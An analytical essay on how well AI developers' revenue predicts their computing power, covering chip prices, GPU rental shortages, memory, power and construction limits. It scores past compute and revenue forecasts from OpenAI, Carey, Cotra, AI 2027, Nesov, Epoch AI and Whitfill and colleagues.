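A forecaster could have corrected the chip figure in advance. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 cost about $25,600 in 2025 and a GB200 about $37,000. A GB200 has 2.53 times the computing power of an H100, or about 1.75 times as much per dollar. Multiplying that by the 1.6-fold growth in spending gives 2.8-fold growth, only 10% below the actual figure. By contrast, a forecaster could not have used a public price list to predict how much Anthropic's revenue per chip would change.

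This test is easier to pass than it looks, because Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's chip shipments by dividing its revenue by chip prices. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, provided an independent check when he said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and its close relatives) and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's method gives 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. The estimates are accurate enough to show a tripling, but not to show whether growth changed from 2.5× to 2.3×.

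Price changes cause most of the remaining mismatch between revenue and computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the average H100 cost about $30,700 in 2023, when the chips were scarce. By 2025 the price had fallen enough that $1 billion bought about 20% more of them. Nvidia's large margin could also shrink. A B200 costs about $6,400 to make and, at a 75% gross margin, sells for $25,600. If competition cut the margin to 60%, the price would fall to $16,000 and the same revenue would represent 60% more chips. In a price war, Nvidia's revenue could stop growing while the world's computing power kept rising quickly.

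The growth of Google's TPUs could make Nvidia's revenue a worse guide to the world's total computing power. If a customer switches from Nvidia's chips to TPUs, the world may gain compute while Nvidia loses sales. Networking's share of Nvidia's data center revenue also rose from 11% in 2024 to 18% in one quarter of 2025, which by itself would make data center revenue overstate the growth in chip sales by about 8%.

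Chips come into use some time after they are sold. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installing new hardware took about three months, and later that year that it took only weeks. But Nvidia may record the revenue when it ships chips to a server maker, before a cloud company has received anything.

### When demand outruns supply

Factories can't make more chips as soon as a developer's sales jump, so for a while the extra money raises the price of existing chips.

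Suppose cloud companies have 1 million chips for rent. One developer rents a fifth of them and other customers rent the rest. Everyone has a fixed budget, and the price settles at the level where every chip is rented. Then the developer's sales surge and it triples its budget. Cloud companies order more chips, which arrive a year later.

| | Before the surge | Just after | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
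| Chips for rent | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Developer's budget per hour | $400,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Everyone else's budget per hour | $1,600,000 | $1,600,000 | $1,600,000 |
| Rent per chip-hour | $2.00 | $2.80 | $1.87 |
| Developer's chips | 200,000 | 429,000 | 643,000 |
| Everyone else's chips | 800,000 | 571,000 | 857,000 |

Just after the surge, the developer's budget has tripled but its compute has only doubled, because each dollar buys 29% less. The other customers lose the chips the developer gains, so the world total doesn't change. A year later, rents are lower than at the start, because cloud companies ordered slightly more chips than the new budgets could support at the old price.

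Conditions in the first half of 2026 were much like those in the middle column. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. A dollar therefore bought 28% less time on the same chip. Half of the providers SemiAnalysis asked didn't have enough H100s or similar chips left for even a small cluster of 64. Some customers renewed contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, although newer chips were much faster.

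SemiAnalysis helps arrange chip rentals and sells data on them, so it has a reason to describe the market as exciting. But Epoch AI also found that rental prices had risen about 30% by May and named OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause.

Buyers' reactions to a shortage can also make it worse. Developers kept renewing clusters they might otherwise have returned, in case they couldn't get them back. Smaller cloud companies rushed to order hardware before prices rose further. Cloud companies change their posted prices for short-term rentals only occasionally, so a forecaster can learn more about that market from how many chips are available than from the price.

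*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that chip rents and token prices moved in opposite directions in 2026. Rents rose over most of the year, so tokens must have become cheaper. A likely reason is that each chip could produce many more tokens than before, which let developers cut prices while they competed for chips. Someone who watched only token prices might have concluded instead that demand was weak.

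### The first signs of slack

By late November, parts of the rental market had a surplus of supply, which had appeared within a few weeks, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. Days later, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that, according to brokers, some start-ups may have committed to more servers than they needed. Parekh writes that Anthropic returned chips and that SpaceX cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11, presumably per chip-hour.

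The price indexes are less alarming. According to *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, the data company Ornn found that renting a B200 cost $8.92 an hour in early December, up from $6.38 three months before. SemiAnalysis reported a rise from $5.52 to $6.62. Ornn saw only a small, one-time dip in the short-term market.

These accounts can be consistent with each other. Even after its price cut, SpaceX was charging more than either index, so it may have been lowering an unusually high price rather than responding to a fall in market prices. A three-month average can also hide a drop in the last two weeks. It is too early to call this a glut, though the shortage has clearly eased for some buyers.

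Some of the new supply comes from a change in US law rather than weaker sales. New rules restrict the use of advanced chips in data centers that serve Chinese customers. The head of General Compute, a small cloud company, estimated that the rules might return about one gigawatt to the market, but he didn't expect an extreme surplus. One gigawatt is about half of OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025. Bank analysts say the rules could cut Nvidia's sales by as much as $66 billion next year.

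A fall in rents has little immediate effect on the world's total computing power. If Anthropic returns chips to SpaceX, Anthropic has less compute, but someone else can use them. Lower rents affect the total later, when cloud companies decide how many new chips to order.

### Memory, packaging and factories

An AI chip consists of processor dies and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which a factory joins in a step called advanced packaging. A shortage of dies, memory or packaging capacity limits the number of finished chips. According to Epoch AI, packaging and memory limited production in 2025, but the supply of processor dies did not. By early 2026, SemiAnalysis was also reporting a tight supply of processor dies from the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading AI chips.

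Memory has become the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI finds that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) makes up 63% of what AI chips' components cost, up from 52% in early 2024. If the price of HBM rises by half, a chip that cost $6,400 to make will cost about $8,400. If the seller keeps its 75% margin, the chip's price rises by almost a third and a fixed budget buys 24% fewer chips. If the seller keeps its price the same, its margin falls to 67% and buyers get as many chips as before. Large margins can therefore keep a memory shortage from raising chip prices for a while, and revenue figures alone don't show whether sellers or buyers are paying for it.

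Rising prices for ordinary memory also caused problems. SemiAnalysis expected contract prices for two common kinds in the first quarter of 2026 to be roughly four to five times what they were a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned projects that no longer looked profitable, while demand for compute was surging.

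Each step in the supply chain takes a different amount of time to expand. These are rough, typical figures:

| What has to be added | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Installing servers that have arrived | A few weeks to three months |
| New chip packaging lines | One to two years |
| A large data center | One to three years |
| A factory for memory or processors | Two to four years |
| A large grid connection or new gas turbines | Several years |

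TSMC started building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and began volume production there at the end of 2024. A memory company that started a new factory in response to Anthropic's sales surge in early 2026 would probably sell that factory's first chips in 2028 or later. Revenue can affect the world's compute sooner only if suppliers have spare capacity or had already expected the growth.

These delays put buyers on waiting lists. In the spring of 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that new Blackwell systems wouldn't be available until June or July, and that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Such bookings are more useful than any company's revenue for forecasting computing power a few months ahead.

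Memory supply also lets forecasters look somewhat further ahead, because existing factories will make most of it. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million AI agents at once on leading models, or billions on efficient open models. Even a good forecast of memory supply leaves a fivefold uncertainty about how much work the chips could do.

### Power, construction and local votes

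Chips add to the world's working compute only if they have electricity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that AI computing uses tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York State. The computing power of the largest data center has doubled every seven months, while its electrical capacity has doubled every ten. More efficient chips account for the difference.

If the world's compute grows 2.5× a year and computing power per watt improves 1.4× a year, AI's electricity use would grow about 1.8× a year. Starting from 20 gigawatts, it would reach about 115 gigawatts after three years, nearly a quarter of average US electricity use today. Chip factories could conceivably support that growth. Finding the power would be much harder, because utilities usually plan for demand to grow a few percent a year.

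Companies can sometimes build faster by avoiding the grid. In 2024, xAI got its first Memphis data center running in about four months by using an empty factory and bringing in gas turbines. But SemiAnalysis reports that turbine prices have jumped, so not every company can do the same. High revenue helps a developer pay for turbines, but it doesn't shorten the manufacturer's waiting list for everyone.

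Local opposition is a growing obstacle to data center construction in the United States. On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states that would restrict construction, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents worry about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

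The votes will probably have little direct effect on the world total, because they apply to individual places and a company that loses one site can look for another. Moving still takes time, especially if the new site needs its own power connection. The effect would be much larger if whole states adopted similar limits. Faster growth in AI sales could strengthen the opposition by bringing more proposals to more towns.

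### Counting chips instead of dollars

These limits suggest another way to forecast a developer's compute, which starts from factories and leaves out budgets:

growth in a developer's compute = growth in computing power per chip × growth in the number of chips made × growth in the developer's share

Google's TPUs illustrate the first two terms. Broadcom shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, or roughly 800,000 chips. The total computing power of the chips shipped doubled, so the average chip was about 1.2 times as powerful.

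Suppose that each year for the next few years, chips become 35% more powerful, factories make 65% more of them, and a developer's share of the total supply grows by half. The developer's compute then grows 1.35 × 1.65 × 1.5 = 3.3-fold a year. When its share stops growing, growth falls to 2.2-fold a year. Growth in chip production could also slow. Chipmakers can increase AI chip output quickly while they take over factory capacity that once served phones and laptops, but after that they need new factories.

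Both this equation and the one based on budgets are true by definition, so if two forecasts disagree, their assumptions must differ. If AI spending stopped growing, for example, a forecaster who starts from budgets might assume that a dollar buys 40% more compute each year and forecast 1.4× growth in the compute sold. A forecaster who starts from factories might expect 30% more chips, each 20% more powerful, and forecast 1.56×.

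The spending and production forecasts can both be right only if prices fall faster than usual. To sell the additional chips to buyers with flat budgets, chip companies would have to charge about 10% less per unit of compute than the budget forecast assumed. Nvidia could afford that for some time. Cutting its gross margin from 75% to 50% would halve the price of a B200.

But it could do this only once. After several years of flat spending, chip companies would build fewer factories and might also spend less on designing better chips, so the forecast based on factories would have to come down too. Existing factories, orders and power connections predict compute in 2027 better than revenue does. Revenue matters much more for compute in 2030, because it affects which factories and power plants companies start building now.

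## Forecasts that relied on the link, and how they fared

Forecasters were already projecting AI's compute from budgets in 2018. AI developers had almost no revenue then, so forecasters had to guess how much a company or government might be willing to spend.

### Guesses about willingness to spend

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is growth of about 11.5-fold a year. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman told a US congressional committee that the company expected that pace to continue for another five years.

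Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, examined how long anyone could afford the growth in training compute. The largest training run at the time, for the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, cost about $10 million. The compute used in the largest runs was growing roughly tenfold a year, while the price of compute fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest run was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that pace, a technology company willing to spend $20 billion on one run would reach its limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years, and the US government, spending 1% of GDP, would reach its limit in five or six years. Much cheaper specialised chips might extend the trend to ten years.

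The trend broke almost at once. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* reports that the largest training run's compute doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after about ten doublings in the previous three years. Staying on trend would have taken about 100 times the compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3 may have cost $5 million to $12 million, so that would have cost around $1 billion, far below Carey's $20 billion limit. Companies could have afforded it but had little commercial reason to spend that much. OpenAI's revenue was still only $28 million in 2022. Carey had called these limits upper bounds and noted that growth might stop sooner if AI proved less economically useful.

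OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 with about 125 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero used five years earlier. If the 2018 trend had continued, GPT-4 would have used about 200,000 times as much.

In a 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive, Ajeya Cotra replaced the compute trend with an explicit budget. She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost about $1 billion in 2025, and that this cost would double every two years until it reached about 1% of US GDP. Her starting level was reasonable, since Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, estimates that the leading models of early 2025 each used about 100,000 H100s for three and a half months, which would cost about $500 million at $2 per chip-hour. But her growth rate was only a third of the rate that Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, found for the years before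 her forecast period began.

### AI 2027's compute forecast

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes human AI researchers during 2027. Its supplement on computing power, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), is one of the few forecasts detailed enough to check line by line.

Dean started with chip production, forecasting that computing power per unit of chip area would grow 1.35× a year and that the chip area produced would grow 1.65× a year. The world's stock of compute would therefore grow about 2.25× a year. Dean expected the leading developer's share of that stock to grow about 1.5× a year, so the leader's compute would grow 3.4× a year. Dean then divided that growth by the expected improvement in price-performance to get the leader's compute budget.

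Revenue came from a separate projection, used mainly to show that the leader could pay, so an error in revenue would not have changed the compute forecast. Dean summarizes revenue and costs as both growing around 3× a year, but costs grow at about 2.5× in the yearly figures.

| | Forecast for 2025 | Outcome | Forecast for 2026 | Estimate in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World stock at year-end, in H100-equivalents | 18 million | about 20 million sold | 40 million | about 52 million |
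| Spending on AI data centers | $400 billion | $404 billion | $600 billion | $790 billion |
| Leader's average compute, in H100-equivalents | 1 million | 0.9 million (OpenAI) | 4 million | 3.8 million (OpenAI) |
| Leader's revenue | $14 billion | $13 billion (OpenAI) | $45 billion | $35–38 billion (OpenAI), $53 billion (Anthropic) |
| Leader's compute costs | $16 billion | $16.3 billion (OpenAI) | $40 billion | $50 billion (OpenAI), $29 billion (Anthropic) |

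The 2026 estimate for the world assumes that growth continues at the recent rate of 2.6× a year. The estimate of OpenAI's average compute assumes that the company ends the year with 5.5 gigawatts and that its computing power per watt rises 40%. The estimates for Anthropic assume that its fourth-quarter compute bill matches the third quarter's and that its revenue stays at an annual rate of $81 billion. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) cites that rate from a November filing, in which the company also warned that growth may slow sharply.

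Dean's forecast for 2025 was very accurate, although another table in the same document gives lower compute costs, $12.5 billion for 2025 and $30 billion for 2026. The forecast was less accurate on growth rates than on levels. OpenAI's computing power grew 4.5-fold in 2025, compared with a forecast of 3.4-fold. Its share of the world total rose by about half, as forecast, so the whole error came from the world total, which roughly tripled. Dean had expected packaging and memory to limit production, and thought a shortage of processor wafers very unlikely before 2028. Wafers were tight by early 2026, but the world total still exceeded the forecast.

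The 2026 figures are a better test of whether revenue predicts compute spending. Anthropic beat the revenue forecast by nearly a fifth but will probably spend about a quarter less on compute than Dean expected. OpenAI fell short on revenue but plans to spend a quarter more on compute than Dean expected. Dean's figures imply a ratio of compute spending to revenue of 0.89 for 2026. The two companies' combined ratio is about the same, but OpenAI's is about 1.4 and Anthropic's about 0.54. Applying the 0.89 ratio to either company alone would have produced a badly wrong forecast, even with perfect knowledge of its revenue.

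Dean also misjudged how the leading AI company would use its chips. The forecast had 30% of the company's compute serving outside customers in 2025, falling to 13% by late 2027 as AI research took a larger share. OpenAI used about half of its compute for inference in 2025, and Anthropic's share was probably even higher in mid-2026. Customers therefore matter more to compute than the scenario assumed.

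The forecast that the leader will use about 10 gigawatts in December 2027 cannot be checked yet. If OpenAI has 5 to 6 gigawatts at the end of this year, it needs to grow by a factor of 1.7 to 2 next year to reach 10, which is slower growth than in any year since 2023.

### A trend drawn through two points

One objection to the revenue forecast was that it rested on two data points from one company: OpenAI's revenue of $1 billion in 2023 and about $4 billion in 2024. Dean assumed that growth would slow from 4× to 3.5× and then to just over 3×, but had little evidence about how quickly it would slow.

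The forecast had some other support. Epoch AI's revenue data contained several points a year, though only for about two years. The forecasting company FutureSearch had studied how long the fastest-growing companies took to go from $1 billion to $100 billion in revenue. That time had been shrinking, and a leading AI company that took four years would set a record but still fit the trend. FutureSearch also outlined which kinds of AI agents might bring in the revenue, and arrived at $100 billion by mid-2027.

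The trend held, although the objection was fair. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares a predicted run rate of $18 billion at the end of 2025 with an actual $20 billion. The scenario predicted that the leading company would reach $55 billion by the end of 2026. OpenAI is now at about $50 billion and Anthropic is at $81 billion or more. If Anthropic grew another 23% by the middle of 2027, it would have gone from $1 billion to about $100 billion in two and a half years, compared with the four years in FutureSearch's forecast.

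Some of this success is luck. A forecast about "the leading company" can come true through whichever company does best, and Dean had assumed for illustration that it would be OpenAI. But forecasters who responded to a survey about AI progress in 2025, which Epoch AI helped to analyse, underestimated the leading developers' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

The AI Futures Project judged that progress across all its measures ran at about 65% of the predicted speed, but that compute growth was mostly on pace. The possible exception was the size of the largest single training run. The project was very unsure, but its best guess in early 2026 was that no developer had yet done a run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. If that guess was right, a developer's total compute can grow fourfold in a year while its largest run hardly grows.

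Company valuations, which affect how much developers can raise for compute, lagged behind the scenario in 2025 but have nearly caught up in 2026. OpenAI reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, puts Anthropic's value at its share sale at $1.5 trillion, and its shares have since risen 45%. Anthropic is therefore worth about $2.2 trillion, compared with the $2.5 trillion predicted for the leading developer.

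### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

Nesov asked what happens when budgets stop rising. The argument concerns training systems, meaning the chips that a developer can use together to train one model:

| Year | Training system | Computing power, in H100s | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 chips, for GPT-4 | 7,200 | |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 100,000 | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips in Abilene, Texas | 1.1 million | $22–28 billion |
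| 2028 | If the trend continues | about 15 million | $140 billion |
| 2030 | If the trend continues | | $770 billion |

Computing power grew about 160-fold from the 2022 system to the one planned for 2026, or 3.55× a year. The cost of a system was rising 2.35× a year, and better price-performance accounted for most of the rest. Nesov considered a $140 billion system borderline plausible for 2028, but thought nobody would pay $770 billion for one in 2030 unless AI had become far more capable and a transformative commercial success. Otherwise, Nesov expected spending to level off by about 2029 and compute to grow only 1.4× a year, the rate at which price-performance improved.

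At 3.55× a year, compute grows 2,000-fold in the six years from 2022 to 2028. If growth then slows to 1.4× a year, the next 2,000-fold increase takes about 22 years, until 2050.

Commenters disagreed about whether the 1.4× was too low or too high. One used the same kind of chip supply factors as Dean and calculated that if chip production still grew 1.3× a year and chips improved 1.2×, compute would grow about 1.55×. Nesov reached a similar figure by allowing investment to rise 10% a year, since the largest companies of 2050 will be richer than today's. At that rate, the second 2,000-fold increase would come sooner, in about 2045. Another commenter suggested that chip companies' profit margins would collapse once demand stopped growing. Nesov replied that removing the margins entirely would cut a system's cost by 60% at most, which saves about three years out of 22. A third commenter expected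 flat sales to hold back chip companies' research, which would make the slowdown worse.

The commenters also disagreed about how to tell whether funding would continue. Nesov took today's technology giants as evidence that a product mildly useful to everyone in the world can earn on the order of $100 billion a year, enough to support a 5-gigawatt, $200 billion project every two years. A commenter replied that estimates of a future market are very speculative, whereas investors can see the revenue from past spending before they decide whether to spend more. Forecasters should therefore predict revenue and check their predictions against actual revenue as it comes in.

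The part of Nesov's forecast that predicted fast growth has held up so far. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest data center has grown 3.3× a year. The part that predicted slower growth depends on future sales, so nobody can check it before about 2029.

The commenter's advice allows a provisional check. Replacing a $770 billion system every two years would cost a developer $385 billion a year. At Anthropic's latest ratio of compute spending to revenue, 0.58, that requires at least $660 billion in annual revenue, and more if the company also needs other chips to serve its customers. Anthropic's revenue would have to grow about eightfold from $81 billion, which means doubling every year for three years. That growth rate would have seemed absurd in April 2025. It is now much slower than the company's recent growth, though far faster than companies of that size have normally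 grown.

Anthropic's contracts average $117 billion a year, which already exceeds Nesov's plateau of $100 billion a year for the 5-gigawatt projects. However, the contracts cover all of the company's computing, while Nesov's figure is for one training system.

### Epoch AI's search for precedents

In October 2025, Epoch AI examined OpenAI's revenue forecast. OpenAI expected revenue of $13 billion in 2025, then growth of 2.3×, 2× and 1.6× over the next three years, reaching about $100 billion in 2028. Epoch AI looked for companies that had grown as fast from as high a starting revenue, leaving out growth that came mainly from mergers.

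Only four US companies in the past fifty years had gone from under $1 billion to over $10 billion in revenue in three years: Moderna during the pandemic, the gas exporter Cheniere Energy, Uber and Google. Google was the only one that went on to reach $100 billion.

No US company had grown from about $10 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue in three years. Tesla and Meta were the fastest, at seven years. Nvidia, Apple and Amazon took eight, Walmart nine and Google ten. The median growth rate over those periods was 1.3× a year. Outside the United States, TikTok's owner ByteDance grew that much in five years, after adjusting for inflation.

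Epoch AI also looked for companies with more than $10 billion of revenue that had more than doubled it in a single year. Nvidia had done so twice, Gilead Sciences once with a new hepatitis C drug, and Cheniere once during a rise in gas prices. Revenue at both Gilead and Cheniere levelled off and fell over the next two years.

The record suggested that OpenAI would probably miss its target. Epoch AI found some reasons for optimism in OpenAI's current growth of 3× a year and in a rough estimate of the market. If OpenAI's products made remote-compatible work 10% more productive, and it captured a tenth of the gain, it could earn about $220 billion a year:

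$110 trillion world output × 20% remote-compatible × 10% × 10% = $220 billion

Sales in 2026 grew faster than the historical pattern. Growth at the median rate of 1.3× would have given OpenAI about $17 billion this year, and growth at Nvidia's best rate would have given it about $27 billion. OpenAI will probably take in $35 billion to $38 billion. Anthropic's revenue is on course to rise nearly twelvefold, from $4.5 billion in 2025 to about $53 billion. If its 2027 revenue is just a quarter above its annualized November rate, it will pass $100 billion that year.

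In August, You and Bye suggested two explanations for this. AI may be on a different path from earlier technologies, with each new level of ability opening a new market. Or coding agents may have caused a one-time surge, like the one that took OpenAI from $28 million in 2022 to a $1 billion run rate in 2023, before its growth slowed to 3×. Gilead and Cheniere show that a company can double its sales and then stop growing.

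Epoch AI also predicted that if OpenAI missed its revenue forecast, it would at a minimum have to scale back its data center plans, because its deals with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom implied about $1.3 trillion of spending within a decade. OpenAI is ahead of that forecast so far in 2026, so the prediction has not been tested, though OpenAI's own later targets come closer to a test.

### OpenAI's projections for itself

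OpenAI's forecast of 2.3× growth implied about $30 billion of revenue in 2026. The actual figure will likely be about $35 to $38 billion, or 17 to 27% higher. The upper estimate assumes that the run rate grows smoothly. The lower estimate is based on quarterly reports. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's, which puts OpenAI's at about $10 billion, up about 50% from the second quarter.

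OpenAI's forecast of its cash needs was much less accurate. It expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, 80% more than it planned at the start of the year, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), so the original plan was about $25 billion. If that plan assumed revenue close to the $30 billion forecast, OpenAI took in $5 billion to $8 billion more than it expected and still needed an extra $20 billion, which means its spending exceeded the plan by at least $25 billion. Compute is its largest cost, so a forecaster who used the revenue plan to predict compute would probably have predicted too little.

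OpenAI's most recent target failed in the opposite direction. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected the $70 billion run rate. A day later, in early October, *OpenAI tries to reassure investors with annualized revenue target* (Rao, 2026) reported a target of $70 billion or more by the end of the year, this time by OpenAI's own accounting. Reaching it required 40% growth in a quarter.

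Steady growth toward $70 billion would have brought the run rate to about $63 billion by the end of November, which fits the 20% shortfall Forlini describes. The target had seemed reasonable after the third quarter's 50% growth, when customers liked GPT-6, but it depended on the next model doing as well.

Within one year, OpenAI underestimated its annual revenue, underestimated its spending by more, and then overestimated a single quarter's growth. Outsiders know far less about its customers and contracts, so their forecasts of compute from revenue should allow for errors at least as large. One outside forecast, Heninger's extrapolation of capital, was also too low for both OpenAI and Anthropic.

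### From slower spending to slower progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) went a step further in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, using OpenAI's compute budget to forecast what its models could do. They measured ability by time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute also grew exponentially.

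In their model, a longer horizon comes from more training compute or from better algorithms, which get more out of the same compute. Better algorithms come from experiments, and experiments also need compute. After a short adjustment period:

growth in algorithmic efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth in experimental compute

Here λ measures how much extra experiments speed up discovery, and β measures how much harder discovery gets as algorithms improve. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the two effects combine into one:

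growth in time horizon = e × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth in compute

Here, e is the elasticity of time horizon to training compute, and growth means the logarithm of the yearly factor. The paper sets e at about 0.45 and λ ÷ β at about 0.95, which gives a multiplier of about 0.89. If compute grows 4× a year, the time horizon grows about 3.4× a year and doubles roughly every seven months. If compute growth slows to 2× a year, which is half as fast in logarithms, the horizon grows about 1.8× a year and takes more than 13 months to double.

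Whitfill and colleagues took OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending up to 2030 and assumed that the compute each dollar buys would keep growing at its historical rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute stays near its trend until about 2028, then grows more slowly. Models that succeed half the time at month-long tasks arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. The delay is seven years for models that succeed 80% of the time. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period.

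The authors tested one part of the model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use nearly the same algorithms and differ only in compute. A single elasticity explained about 91% of the variation in time horizon within the families, or 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently each model used its training compute. There was some sign of diminishing returns at the top, and allowing for this increased the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven.

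The model's most important assumption is that only compute drives the discovery of better algorithms. It therefore excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more hardware. In the model, adding a million AI researchers would not speed up algorithmic progress without more chips for experiments. The authors say their forecast holds only until such a feedback loop begins.

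The paper also considers the case where human researchers matter too. Halving compute growth would then reduce time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But this assumes that staff numbers keep growing at a steady rate, so it doesn't cover the disputed case, in which AI researchers multiply as models improve. In a survey reported by the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's technical staff put the median speedup of their coding at 2×. The project thought research as a whole had sped up much less because experiments still had to wait for compute. That supports the paper's assumption, but the evidence dates from early 2026, and models have improved a great deal since.

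Whitfill and colleagues took their forecast's $350 billion compute budget from a September 2025 report in The Information, but OpenAI has since more than doubled its projected compute spending. Higher spending means more compute, but the model's slowdown depends on how fast spending grows. OpenAI's reported commitments would be consistent with spending growing about 60% a year from 2026. With price-performance improving 40% a year, its compute would grow about 2.2× a year, and the time horizon would double about once a year. So the slowdown could still come, perhaps earlier than the paper predicts.

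The paper also treats the budget as fixed, although slower progress would probably reduce OpenAI's sales and planned compute, and faster progress might raise both.

### The forecasts scored

The table uses yearly growth factors unless it states otherwise.

| Forecast | Predicted growth | Actual growth so far | What explains the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018: largest training run | 11.5× for five more years | about 2.6×, from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4 | Funding: developers had little revenue to justify larger runs |
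| Carey, 2018: the same trend | Ends within 3.5 to 10 years | Slowed sharply by 2021 | Funding: companies stopped well below what they could afford |
| Cotra, 2020: cost of the largest run | 1.4× from 2025 | Unclear; 2.8× in earlier years | Too early to say |
| Dean, 2025: world compute | 2.25× | about 3× in 2025, 2.6× in the latest year | Supply in 2025: better chips; funding in 2026: higher spending |
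| Dean, 2025: leader's compute | 3.4× | 4.5× in 2025 (OpenAI) | Supply: the world total grew faster, and the share grew as predicted |
| Dean, 2025: leader's revenue in 2026 | 3.2× | 2.7–2.9× (OpenAI), nearly 12× (Anthropic) | Revenue: customers moved toward Anthropic |
| Nesov, 2025: training systems | 3.55×, then 1.4× after about 2028 | 3.3× for the largest data center | Little error yet; the slowdown depends on future revenue |
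| Epoch AI, 2025: historical base rate | 1.3× | 2.7–2.9× (OpenAI) | Revenue: AI sales grew faster than any precedent |
| OpenAI, 2025: its revenue in 2026 | 2.3× | 2.7–2.9× | Revenue: higher than planned |
| OpenAI, October 2026: its run rate | 1.4× in one quarter | Flat over two months | Revenue: a poorly received model |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025: OpenAI's compute | Near trend until about 2028, then slower | 4.5× in 2025, about 4× expected in 2026 | Too early to say; OpenAI has since raised its planned spending |
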